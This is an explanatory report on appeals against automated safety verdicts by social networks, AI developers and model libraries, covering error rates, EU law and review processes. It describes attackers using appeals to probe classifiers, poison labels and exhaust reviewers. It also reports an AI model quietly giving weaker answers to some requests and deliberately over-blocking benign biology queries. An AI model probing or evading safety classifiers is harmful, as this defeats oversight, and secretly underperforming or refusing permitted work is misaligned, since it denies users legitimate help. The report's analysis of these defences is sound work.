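# Appeals against automated AI safety decisions, and their abuse by attackers

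## Automated safety verdicts and how they go wrong

An automated safety verdict is a computer system's decision about whether an item, request or account breaks a safety rule, together with the action that follows. Social networks use these systems to remove posts and suspend accounts, AI developers use them to block requests to their models, and software hosts use them to mark files as dangerous. The systems make mistakes, so most operators let people appeal by asking for a verdict to be reconsidered. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users of online platforms a legal right to appeal, and calls the appeal a complaint. Some attackers also appeal, using the same channel as honest users.

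A hospital doctor treating a snakebite patient asks an AI model how the venom lowers blood pressure. Someone with no patient asks the same question while testing which phrasings the safety system blocks. The system blocks both. Each then writes that they are a clinician, that the question was medical and that they want the decision reviewed. A reviewer who has only the two messages cannot tell which came from the doctor.

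Beneficial and dangerous research overlap in biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic's post about its AI model Claude Fable 5, gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic says sophisticated attackers know about this overlap and disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

### From a score to a verdict

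Many of these systems are built around a classifier, a model that scores an input for a kind of harm. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) gives the example of a hate speech classifier, which returns a number between 0 and 1 for its confidence that a post is hate speech. The operator sets thresholds for acting on that score. For example, an operator might automatically remove posts that score above 0.99 and send those between 0.8 and 0.99 to a human reviewer. Raising a threshold spares more harmless posts but also lets more hate speech through.

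How many violations a system must miss to reduce false alarms depends on how well its scores separate violations from harmless items that resemble them. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compared classifiers after setting each one's threshold to flag at most 5% of safe items. The paper's own model caught 78.6% of harmful requests, while a DeepSeek model that had nearly matched it on F1, a common single-number measure of accuracy, caught only 46.6%. If a model's scores cluster near 0 and 1, a stricter threshold misses many real violations as it removes false alarms.

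The operator decides what happens after a flag. A platform may remove the post, show it to fewer people or ban the account. AI developers usually block the reply, though they sometimes soften the block. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a flagged request goes to a less capable Claude model, with a notice to the user, or the conversation pauses if the user has turned switching off. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. Users who think the block was a mistake can report it through a feedback button.

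A scanner inspects files, websites, software or AI models for signs of danger, often by looking for known risky components, and it need not produce a score. Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models, hosts many models as Pickle files, a Python format that can run code when someone loads the file. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that existing scanners mostly judge such a file by the names of the functions it calls. Harmless models need some of the same functions as malicious ones to rebuild themselves.

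A scanner may flag a harmless file because it contains constructs that can run code. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners on artificial files, grouped into families of near-copies. The open-source scanner ModelAudit detected all 70 malicious families but also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones because they contained such constructs. A scan can also end with no verdict. ModelScan, another open-source tool, made no errors on the families it judged, but it judged only 67 of the 135.

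The typical consequence here is a warning label. Hugging Face runs several scanners and displays the most severe label that any of them assigns. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that this policy catches threats that only one scanner detects but also increases false alarms, since one scanner's false positive is enough to get a harmless file labeled "Unsafe".

### Counting the mistakes

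A false positive is a harmless item that the system flags, and a false negative is a harmful item that it fails to flag. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for moderation models, contains an example of each. In the first, someone's harmless disclosure about themselves is flagged. In the second, the statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools, which contains no slur, is passed. An improvement in one kind of error can hide a problem with the other. Purpose-built safety classifiers produced fewer false positives on this benchmark than general-purpose models did, yet Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%.

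Three rates describe these errors. Recall is the share of real violations that the system flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are violations. A low false positive rate does not guarantee high precision.

Suppose a platform checks 10 million items, of which 10,000 (0.1%) are violations, using a classifier with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The classifier flags 9,500 violations, misses 500, and wrongly flags 9,990 of the 9,990,000 harmless items. Its precision is therefore about 49%, so a flagged item is slightly more likely to be harmless than harmful, despite the low false positive rate.

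The general formula appears in *PhreshPhish* (2025), which presents a dataset of phishing websites. With R for recall, F for the false positive rate and r for the base rate (the share of all items that are violations):

precision = (R × r) / (R × r + F × (1 − r))

Holding R and F fixed, precision falls whenever the base rate falls. The same classifier on the same 10 million items gives very different results depending on how much harm there is to find:

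| Share of items that are violations | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95,000 | 9,900 | 90.6% |
| 0.1% | 9,500 | 9,990 | 48.7% |
| 0.01% | 950 | 9,999 | 8.7% |

For this reason *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety service, warns against reading much into precision on a balanced test set, where harmful items are far more common than in real use. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a hypothetical case similar to the one above, in which a defence that stops 90% of attacks and lets through 99.9% of harmless interactions has 47.4% precision when one interaction in a thousand is an attack.

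A false positive rate of 0.1% is realistic for a good system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic classifiers that refuse 0.05% of production traffic, including justified refusals. Other systems have much higher false positive rates. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess its own conversations for misuse. At a 1% false positive rate, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged. With a 1% rate, the wrong flags in the example rise to 99,900 and precision falls below 9%. That may be tolerable when a flag only helps to decide which conversations a human reviews, but it would be disastrous if every flag triggered a ban.

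Figures from real use vary just as widely. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a safety classifier for Polish, cites precision on live user traffic of 77.7% for one model, 31.6% for another and 11.4% for a third. The paper notes that these comparisons are complicated because some models cover categories, such as privacy or elections, that the Polish scheme leaves out. A flag that is correct under the model's own policy then counts as an error under another.

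The same arithmetic applies to scanners. Qin and colleagues found 21 Pickle files labelled "unsafe" in Hugging Face repositories with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They inspected all 21 by hand, and every one was harmless. Malicious files are presumably scarce in such popular repositories, so the result may not hold for obscure uploads. But PickleScan, one of the tools behind Hugging Face's labels, also wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files in their tests. DITTO, their own scanner, checks how a file uses a risky function as well as whether the function is present, and had a false positive rate of 0.7% on their benchmark.

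Wrongful flags are more likely to reach the appeal queue than missed violations. In the worked example, up to 9,990 people have good grounds to appeal. The people responsible for the 500 missed violations have no reason to, so those errors surface only if somebody else objects. TSPA's *User Appeals* notes that some platforms let the person who reported an item appeal a decision to leave it up.

### What people dispute

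Sometimes the classifier misread the item. In March 2021 Twitter suspended users for up to 12 hours because their tweets contained the word "Memphis". TSPA, which recounts the case, also mentions the French town of Bitche, whose name a model trained mostly on English may classify as profanity. An appeal against such an error needs little argument, since anyone who looks at the item can see the mistake.

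Other disputes arise from missing context. When YouTube tightened its policy on Nazi content in 2019, it also took down historical and educational videos. The classifier may well have recognised the imagery correctly in these cases, but it lacked information about the video's purpose, which the uploader has to supply. TSPA adds that text about hate speech shares much of its vocabulary with hate speech, so the groups it most often targets are also more likely to be wrongly flagged when they write about it.

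Sometimes the system applies the rule as its makers intended, and the user thinks the rule is wrong. Goldman (2026) reported such a dispute in June 2026, in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic had disclosed, deep in a 319-page document, that Fable 5 would quietly give weaker answers to some requests about cutting-edge AI development. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected to the secrecy, and many objected to the restriction itself. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, but kept it. In a statement reproduced in *11th June 2026* (Willison, 2026), the company conceded that visible safeguards "can be probed" but said users should see them anyway.

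It can be hard to tell a misreading from a bad rule, because operators sometimes choose to over-block. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are very likely harmless. If the doctor with the snakebite patient had asked in June, the block would have been a false positive in terms of harm, but it would also have been what the designers intended. An appeal claiming that the classifier had malfunctioned would have been wrong about the cause. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt benign uses and retrained it, which cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. For cybersecurity, by contrast, Anthropic chose a wider margin with the more capable Fable 5.1 while it worked on the classifiers.

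### What it means to contest a verdict

Scholars use "contestability" for whatever makes such disputes possible, but they disagree about how much the term covers. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) defines a contestable system as one that stays open to human intervention throughout its life, during design and development as well as after a decision. Based on a literature review, the paper lists five features such a system should have, including explanations, a way to request human review and tools for outside scrutiny. It also lists six practices for developers, ranging from safeguards before launch to third-party oversight. The person affected and the human in charge must be able to exchange arguments about the case, so having a human somewhere in the process is not enough.

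Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability much more narrowly, as the provision of information that a person can use as a basis for demanding revocation of a decision. They use "revocation" to cover a review, a correction or a rerun as well. The evidence has to be strong enough to trigger a review, but not to overturn the decision. They treat whether anybody should use the system at all as a separate question of justification. In their view, experts have to answer that question from the system's whole track record, while a person with a grievance needs to know about only one decision. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, give an intermediate definition that includes both challenges to a particular outcome and attempts to influence how the system will decide in future.

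The narrow account is the more precise test for a single appeal because it focuses on what the doctor was told. If she was told only that her request was unsafe, she has almost nothing to argue against. The narrow account is less useful to the AI researchers, since revoking one verdict would leave the rule in place. They would need to rely on the broad account or take their complaint to a different forum.

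Huang and Grote also call the relationship between the two sides adversarial, because an institution may prefer to hide its errors. With safety verdicts, the institution has reason to distrust the people who appeal too, since an explanation detailed enough for the doctor to dispute is also useful to the person who was testing the system.

### Hostile appellants

TSPA doubts that blatant, deliberate bad actors often appeal, except perhaps in protest. This is a practitioner's judgement, not a measurement. It is plausible for someone who posts abuse and moves on, but less plausible for people who use the appeal itself to attack, and TSPA's own guide to automation lists flooding the appeals process as an adversary tactic. Such attackers have four aims: to find out exactly what is allowed, to get harmful material restored, to exhaust reviewers so that honest appeals wait or get a careless reading,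 and to corrupt the classifier through label poisoning, which means getting wrong labels into its training data.

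## What European law requires of appeals and permits against their misuse

The DSA gives honest and hostile appellants almost the same rights. A platform that removes a post must give reasons, let the user complain for free, have qualified staff supervise the decision on the complaint, and engage with an independent dispute body if the user turns to one. It must also suspend the processing of complaints from people who frequently file clearly unfounded ones, but few skilled attackers would trigger this rule.

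Duties under the EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, depend on the type of service. All hosting services, which store information at a user's request, must give reasons when they restrict something. Online platforms are hosting services that also spread that information to the public at the user's request, and only they must run a complaint system. Micro and small enterprises (those with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in annual turnover or balance sheet total) are exempt from this requirement unless the European Commission has designated them as very large platforms.

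### From removal to complaint

Suppose a history teacher posts a clip of a 1930s Nazi rally on a large social network, with commentary on its propaganda techniques. A classifier scores the clip above the threshold for extremist content, and the network removes it before anyone has looked at it. The DSA allows this. One of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, which guide interpretation but are not binding) mentions removals "exclusively by automated means".

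Under Article 17 the network must send the teacher a statement of reasons no later than the day the removal takes effect, provided it has her contact details. The same duty applies if it demotes the clip, cuts off her advertising income or suspends her account. The statement must cover:

- what the network did, for how long and in which territory;
- the facts it relied on, including whether somebody had reported the clip;
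- whether automated means detected the clip or played a part in the decision;
- the law or contract term that the clip breaks, with an explanation of why it breaks it;
- how she can contest the decision.

The network must explain why the clip falls under the extremism rule as well as cite it. But Article 17's list of what the statement must contain does not include the classifier's score, its threshold or the features that raised the score. The statement must be as precise "as reasonably possible under the given circumstances" and reasonably allow the user to seek redress. This standard is close to Huang and Grote's narrow idea of contestability, in which a person needs enough information to demand a review. A platform worried about attackers could argue that the circumstances justify saying less, but it would have to do so case by case, because Article 17 has no express exception for details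 that would help someone evade the classifier.

Platforms do not have to send a statement of reasons when they remove "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which the recitals describe as material spread by manipulating the service, for instance with bots or fake accounts. A spammer who has lost ten thousand advertisements for counterfeit shoes therefore gets no statement. Someone who posts a single item to test whether the classifier catches it does get one, and so does a network of fake accounts spreading political propaganda, because its content is not commercial. The exception does not extend to complaints. Article 20 lets a user contest a removal whether or not a statement was due, although the time limit runs from the day the platform informs the user, and the spammer may never have been informed.

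The teacher has at least six months from that day to complain, electronically and free of charge. Under the recitals, the platform should not require her to make legal arguments or cite particular provisions. If her complaint gives sufficient grounds to think that the clip was neither illegal nor against the rules, the platform must restore it "without undue delay". Either way, it must send her a reasoned decision. The article sets no deadline in days. The long window helps people who notice a removal late or need time to gather evidence, but it also lets an attacker save up complaints and file them all at once.

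People who report content have the same right. If someone reports real Nazi propaganda and the network leaves it up, that person can complain. This is the main legal route for an appeal to expose a false negative.

Article 20(6) requires suitably qualified staff to supervise the platform's decisions on complaints, and the platform may not leave those decisions to automated systems alone. On a strict reading, a person must look at every complaint, while a looser reading would let a model draft the decisions as long as staff supervise the process and check some of them. The recitals favour the strict reading, because they describe complaint systems as subject to human review where platforms use automated means, but they do not define how thorough that review must be. Under the strict reading, each complaint uses up paid staff time, so the safeguard that protects the teacher also gives an attacker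 a way to exhaust the reviewers.

### The out-of-court body

If the network rejects her complaint, the teacher can take the dispute to an out-of-court body under Article 21. She can also go to the body without complaining to the network first, and she can go to court at any stage. A national regulator, which the DSA calls a Digital Services Coordinator, certifies these bodies for up to five years. Each must be independent of platforms and users, have relevant expertise and pay its members in a way that does not depend on who wins. The body has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in a highly complex dispute. The network must engage with it in good faith but does not have to follow its decision.

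The rules on costs strongly favour users. The teacher pays nothing or a nominal fee. If she wins, the network pays all of the body's fees and her reasonable expenses. If she loses, she does not have to reimburse the network's costs unless the body finds that she "manifestly acted in bad faith".

Without these fee rules, hardly anyone would dispute the removal of a single post. But the rules also let users impose large costs on a platform for little money. Suppose a body charges platforms €100 a case and users €5. Someone who brings 1,000 hopeless disputes spends €5,000 and costs the platform €100,000, not counting its own staff. The bad-faith rule could shift that bill to the attacker, but only if the body finds manifest bad faith and the platform can collect the money. A platform may also refuse to engage when a dispute about the same item on the same grounds has already been resolved. That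 stops an attacker from taking one removed post to several bodies in turn, but not from disputing the removal of 1,000 different posts.

### Suspending people who misuse complaints

Article 23 is the DSA's main provision against abuse, and it both permits and requires platforms to act. A platform "shall suspend" the processing of complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. It must do the same with reports from people who frequently make manifestly unfounded ones, and must suspend service to people who frequently post manifestly illegal content.

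The platform must first send a warning, which according to the recitals should give the reasons for the possible suspension and explain how to challenge it. It then has to assess the individual case, in a timely, diligent and objective manner, using all the relevant facts apparent from the information it has. The article lists four that it must always consider:

- the absolute number of manifestly unfounded complaints within a given period;
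- their proportion of the person's total activity;
- the gravity of the misuse and its consequences;
- the person's intention, where the platform can identify it.

The second factor measures misuse against the number of items posted or reports submitted, and does not mention the number of complaints. Under a literal reading, a prolific poster who files ten absurd complaints looks better than a rare poster who files the same ten. It makes more sense to compare a person's abusive complaints with their other complaints, and a platform can also do this because it must consider all relevant facts.

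The DSA limits a suspension to "a reasonable period of time" but does not specify a number of days. The platform must publish its policy in its terms and conditions, with examples of the facts it weighs and the length of the suspension. Anyone it suspends must be able to seek redress. Platforms must also report how many such suspensions they impose.

The phrase "manifestly unfounded" limits Article 23 the most. Under the recitals, a complaint is manifestly unfounded when a layperson can see that it is unfounded "without any substantive analysis". A thousand copies of the same insult would qualify, as would a complaint claiming that a video of a cat is a protected historical document. A false but coherent claim that a propaganda clip belongs to a university course would not, because somebody would have to investigate to find out that it is false.

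Article 23 does not cover an attacker who files three plausible complaints from each of 40 accounts, even if the platform has good evidence of the attacker's purpose. No account has filed often, and none of the 120 complaints is manifestly unfounded. Intention is one of the factors for judging whether a person frequently submits manifestly unfounded complaints, so it cannot make a plausible complaint manifestly unfounded.

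Article 23 applies to individuals, entities and complainants rather than accounts, so a platform that can show that one person controls all 40 accounts has a good case for counting their complaints together. The platform could then easily show that the person complains "frequently", but showing that the complaints are "manifestly unfounded" would be as hard as before.

According to the recitals, the misuse rules do not prevent the platform from taking other measures under its terms and conditions, or stop anyone from suing the attacker for damages. The platform could close the accounts for breaking a rule against fake identities. But if it closes them because of their posts, each closure brings a new statement of reasons and another six months in which to complain.

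There is a good argument for keeping Article 23 this narrow. A failed appeal may still have been honest, and the reviewer's first impression may be wrong. If a platform could suspend people for complaints that were merely mistaken, the users its classifier misjudged most often would be the first to lose their right to complain. Members of groups targeted by hate speech would be especially exposed, because their own posts about it are more likely to be wrongly flagged. The drawback of protecting these users is that the DSA leaves careful attackers to ordinary platform security.

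### The case against Meta

The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024. On 24 October 2025, it announced a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram did not let users effectively challenge moderation decisions (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to EUbusiness, neither service's complaint system appeared to let users explain why they disagreed with a decision or supply supporting evidence.

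The teacher's defence is the purpose of her post, and without a text box she has to hope that the reviewer works it out. Article 20(3) requires platforms to "enable and facilitate" complaints that are precise and adequately substantiated, which is hard to reconcile with a form that accepts neither reasons nor evidence.

Tar (2025) reported in *TikTok, Meta question EU findings of DSA breaches over researchers, user appeals* that Meta and TikTok both disputed the findings, saying that they had already made changes and that the conclusions misrepresented their compliance. A preliminary finding is an accusation that the company can answer, and the Commission never followed this one with a decision that Meta had broken the law.

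The case ended in a settlement instead. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made Meta's commitments legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Users should therefore see the resulting changes by the end of March 2027. According to the Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), users who appeal will get a text box for their explanation and will be able to attach up to three files. People reporting illegal content will reach the form within two clicks, instead of the previous 11 to 20.

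The settlement does not establish that Meta's appeals are now lawful. The Commission told Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, that closing the case did not mean Meta complied with all the rules on reporting content, and that it could open new proceedings. The Commission has no other case open on Meta's moderation decisions or complaint system.

The promises also leave open who will read the new text box. Repro Uncensored, an organisation that monitors online censorship, told Ströbele Romero that it had documented more than 700 reports across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them in EU countries, and that account holders said their attempts to get redress under the DSA had largely failed. Because these people sought the organisation out, their reports cannot show how often Meta's appeals fail. Its founder, Martha Dimitratou, wants Meta to explain who will examine the evidence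 and how much of that work it will automate, and wants the Commission to press for deadlines for lifting wrongful bans. Those demands concern Article 20(6) and the vague "timely" standard, and a text box addresses neither.

The change also helps hostile appellants, because the free-text explanation and three attachments that the teacher needs to prove her purpose can also be used to present an invented one. Meta is under pressure to detect more abuse as well. On 3 December 2026, in another part of the same proceedings, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements, partly because it lacked measures to detect the fake accounts that post them in bulk. If the Commission confirms that view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The natural response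 is more aggressive detection, which will produce more wrongful removals for the complaint system to catch.

### What auditors found

Platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must pay for an outside audit every year. The auditor's opinion on each obligation can be positive, positive with comments or negative. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compared the results for 21 platforms and two search engines.

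Across all obligations, negative opinions fell from 11% to 6% in a year, but they rose for the rules on appeals. Content moderation drew the most negative opinions, and KPMG singles out Article 20 on complaints, Article 23 on misuse and Article 22, which gives priority to reports from approved expert organisations known as trusted flaggers. It attributes the rise to delays, weak handling of disputes and inadequate controls on trusted flaggers and misuse. So at least some platforms handle honest complaints poorly and have not properly set up the defence against dishonest ones.

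Platforms performed worst on the duty to tell people who report content promptly what the platform decided and how they can contest it. Auditors gave a negative opinion on compliance with this duty in 43% of the audit reports. Someone who never learns that the platform rejected their report is unlikely to appeal, which weakens the main legal route for correcting false negatives.

Google (2025), whose services EY found compliant with 94% of the audited obligations, objected that a single negative conclusion makes a service's whole audit negative. It added that a negative conclusion may concern only how a company documents its compliance. The first objection is fair, and it explains how 19 of the 23 services could receive a negative overall opinion while auditors were satisfied with the great majority of individual obligations. The second is harder to apply to Articles 20 and 23, where KPMG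 reported delays and weak dispute handling as well as missing controls.

The audits are also least informative where the Commission's concerns were greatest. Auditors gave no overall opinion on Facebook or Instagram because of the number of investigations under way. Even a positive opinion on Article 20 would mean only that the complaint system met the legal requirements, not that it had reached the right decision about the teacher's clip.

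### AI services and verdicts outside the DSA

The DSA was written for services that carry what users say to other people, but an AI model mostly replies to the person who asked. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) accordingly treats only "some aspects" of Claude.ai, its chat service, as falling within the regulation, without listing them. For the parts in scope, it describes Anthropic's measures, which include detecting violations proactively, taking reports from users, acting against accounts and having its search provider block certain web addresses. It also notes that the official reporting templates do not always suit a service like Claude.ai.

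Judging by the definitions, the rules probably cover a feature that lets a user publish a conversation at a link open to anyone, because it stores the user's material and spreads it to the public on request, much as a social network does. They probably don't cover a private chat, which reaches nobody else. The recitals provide that when only some of a provider's services are covered, the rules apply only to those.

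The doctor from the first section, whose question about snake venom was blocked, therefore has no right to complain under Article 20. She might try Article 17, which applies to all hosting services and covers suspension of a service "in whole or in part". She could argue that the chat service is a hosting service because it stores her prompts, and that refusing a prompt suspends part of the service because of what she wrote. The argument is weak, since storage is incidental to generating an answer and she can still use the service for her next question. It would be stronger if Anthropic had closed her account over her stored conversations. Even if that argument succeeded, she would get only a statement of reasons, because only online platforms must provide a complaint system and a private chat is not an online platform.

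A public library of AI models such as Hugging Face stores and distributes what users upload, so disabling access to a model would fall under the same rules as removing a post. A scanner's "Unsafe" label, however, leaves the file in place. Article 17 covers "any restrictions of the visibility" of an item, and a label that only deters users does not obviously restrict visibility, though it may harm the developer just as much as disabling access would.

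The table applies the DSA's definitions to these cases. It assumes that the provider is not a micro or small enterprise.

| Verdict | Statement of reasons | Complaint and out-of-court body |
|---|---|---|
| A social network removes or demotes a post | Yes | Yes |
| A storage service deletes a private file | Yes | No |
| A model library disables access to an upload | Yes | Yes |
| A model library adds a warning label | Doubtful | Doubtful |
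| An AI service takes down a publicly shared chat | Probably | Probably |
| An AI model refuses a private request | Probably not | No |
| Antivirus software blocks a program on someone's computer | No | No |

Where the table has a "no", the provider may still offer an appeal under its own rules, as Anthropic does with its feedback button. It does not have to involve a human or give reasons, and it can stop considering a suspected attacker's appeals without the warning that Article 23 requires.

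### Data protection law and the AI Act

Two other EU laws could fill part of this gap. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, if the person has explicitly consented or if a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome.

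The GDPR can cover a private chat service because, unlike the DSA, it does not depend on publication. However, the decision must have a significant enough effect on the person. One refused question about venom is unlikely to meet that threshold, but a permanent ban on someone who relies on the service for their livelihood might. The DSA sets no such threshold for a removed post, and it protects companies as well as individuals.

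The GDPR also gives organisations more room to act against abuse than the DSA does. Under Article 12, they may refuse or charge for requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive, "in particular because of their repetitive character", but they must prove that the requests are. Many arguable requests from one person could count as excessive, a ground that Article 23 of the DSA does not include.

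Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that significantly affects them and that they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but Article 86 does not oblige it to reconsider the decision. The right covers most uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. Moderating posts and screening requests to AI models are not on that list, so neither the teacher nor the doctor could normally rely on this right.

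Under the Act as published in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the obligations for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses. Because Article 86 depends on the high-risk category, anyone who wants to invoke it should check the current version of the Act.

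## How an appeal is decided

Social networks and AI developers handle an appeal in much the same five steps. First, somebody checks that the appeal qualifies. Second, the operator retrieves the original item and the rule that applied at the time. Third, a reviewer examines the item again. Fourth, the reviewer applies a standard for deciding whether the first verdict should stand. Fifth, the operator carries out the result. The process can break down at any step, but in the European disputes with published figures it most often breaks down at retrieval, and the reviewer never sees the item.

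### The five steps

Anthropic, for example, bans accounts for repeated violations of its usage policy, other breaches of its terms and sign-ups from unsupported locations. To appeal, the user logs in to Claude.ai with the banned account and fills in a form, and the company's Safeguards team can then investigate. Because the form requires a login, the team knows whose records to retrieve, and strangers cannot easily appeal in someone else's name. A user whose organisation is on hold clicks a button to request a review, while a user who has only received a warning has to send an email. Anthropic's help page gives no deadline or standard of review, and the company says replies are taking longer than usual.

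Many appeals to outside bodies end at this first step. User Rights, a Berlin organisation certified under Article 21 of the DSA, rejected 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received as inadmissible, according to Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. About half of those rejections concerned disputes that it considered outside Article 21. (Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in how the system looks.)

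If the appeal qualifies, the reviewer needs the same input the classifier had. For a blocked request to an AI model, that means the whole conversation plus any files and search results. The reviewer also needs the right version of the rule. Suppose the doctor with the snakebite patient asked her question in June, when Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries, and a reviewer takes up her complaint in September, after the company exempted benign uses. The block was correct under the June rule but would be a mistake under the September one. The reviewer should use the September rule to decide whether the doctor can have her answer now, and the June rule to decide whether the classifier malfunctioned.

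The reviewer then needs to know how wrong a verdict must be to justify overturning it. In a fresh review, the reviewer decides the case as if nobody had decided it before. In a deferential review, the reviewer overturns the verdict only if it was unreasonable. The same reviewer might well restore the history teacher's clip of a Nazi rally under a fresh review but leave it down under a deferential one.

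Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* describes the standard used by the Centre, a large out-of-court body in Dublin. Its reviewers decide whether the platform followed its own policies, including any exceptions it makes with reference to human rights. They do not comment on policy in general, so a user who objects to the rule itself is unlikely to get much help.

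The last step can involve more than restoring a post. In one case, TikTok had suspended a Romanian user's account for hate speech. The reviewers found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok followed their recommendation to restore it and remove the strike from the user's record. If the strike had stayed, a post that broke no rule would have brought the user closer to another suspension.

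### A model, an employee or an outside body

A second model is the cheapest reviewer and can check every appeal within seconds. It is most useful when it differs from the original classifier. For example, a model that reads whole sentences will catch the mistake when a filter suspends people for writing "Memphis". A model with the same training data and policy text as the classifier will tend to repeat its mistakes. The DSA does not allow platforms to decide complaints using a model alone.

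An employee can weigh context that a classifier lacks, and can notice when a rule produces absurd results. But employees cost more than a classifier, and they work for the company whose decision is being appealed. Meta (2026) announced in March that AI would take over more of its enforcement, but people would keep a key role in the most critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, expert teams make the final decision on those appeals.

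Users can't easily check whether a human reviewed their appeal. In July 2026 Notebookcheck relayed cases that the New York Times had documented, including that of a woman named Hanson, who appealed against the loss of her account. A week later Meta denied the appeal and told her that it would permanently delete her data and that no further review was possible. The denial looks the same to her whether a human read her appeal and rejected it or no human saw it.

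An outside body has no stake in defending the verdict, and Appeals Centre Europe guarantees that a human will review every case. But outside review is slow. The Centre took 65 days on average to issue a decision. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) gives a median time for out-of-court disputes of 92 days for Maps and 151 for YouTube, while the company's own complaint system typically took two days for Maps and less than one for YouTube. An outside body also depends on the platform to provide the evidence and carry out the decision.

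### Human reviewers disagree

Human reviewers sometimes disagree with each other, so one reviewer's decision may not be the right answer. Such disagreements can be studied on Reddit, where teams of volunteers moderate communities and one moderator can undo what another has done. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million entries from the moderation logs of 24 communities over five years. It counted a logged action as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, had taken conflicting actions on the same item. About one in seven logged actions was disputed, and 46% of these disputes involved a bot. Some comments have several logged actions, so the share of comments in dispute could be somewhat different.

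Many of the disputes with bots were simple corrections. One filter removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because its list for a ban on transgender topics included "tren". When a bot acted first in a disputed case, it removed the content 95% of the time. Cases that went from a bot to a human usually involved a removal followed directly by an approval. The paper also reports that 87% of disputed cases began with a bot and ended with a human, which is hard to reconcile with only 46% involving a bot at all. I trust the direction of the finding more than its size.

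Disputes between humans are a bigger problem for relying on a reviewer to settle an appeal. Trolling made up nearly 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones, and hate speech and harassment were also overrepresented. In these categories, the moderator has to guess what the writer meant. Moderators who reversed a colleague had on average 51 days more experience. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting novices, but the gap is small, and senior moderators may simply have the final say. The paper treats the last action in each case as correct because it stayed on the site. A study needs some such convention, but a third moderator might have reversed the decision again.

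The same paper tested six language models on a balanced sample of 24,000 cases. Each model saw the comment, the community's description and its rules, and had to predict the final decision. Guessing would score about 0.5 on the measure used. The best model, a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.61 on cases that humans had handled without dispute and about 0.51 on cases that humans had disputed. Today's much stronger models may not do much better on this test. If the outcome depended on which moderator acted last, a model could not predict it from the comment. The models also were not shown the surrounding thread or the writer's history.

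These communities chose to publish their logs, most of them are political, and the data end in November 2022. The disputes were among moderators, and few may have started with an appeal. Paid staff with a detailed policy and regular training probably disagree less than volunteers on a conspiracy forum. Still, when a single employee reviews a borderline item, a different one might have decided otherwise. Alipour and colleagues suggest sending ambiguous cases to several moderators or to more experienced ones, which makes the result depend less on who picks up the case.

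### Review without evidence

Moderators who disagree have at least seen the comment. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, is concerned with people who have to challenge a decision without the evidence behind it. Someone who learns that their risk score was 0.73 has an explanation, but cannot check the score, compare it with other people's or test what would have changed it. Stewart lists five ways in which a challenge can fail:

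- the person gets no reason for the decision;
- they get a reason but no evidence with which to check it;
- they have evidence but nowhere to take it;
- they have somewhere to take it, but the reviewer follows no clear standard;
- they win and nothing changes.

Stewart argues that research and regulation concentrate on explaining decisions, and uses 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions to show how much access to the evidence matters. Among the cases that had ended, people with at least partial access to the evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, compared with 1 of 11 for those with no access. Once people had the evidence, the quality of the explanation made almost no difference. The four people who had a detailed explanation but no evidence all lost.

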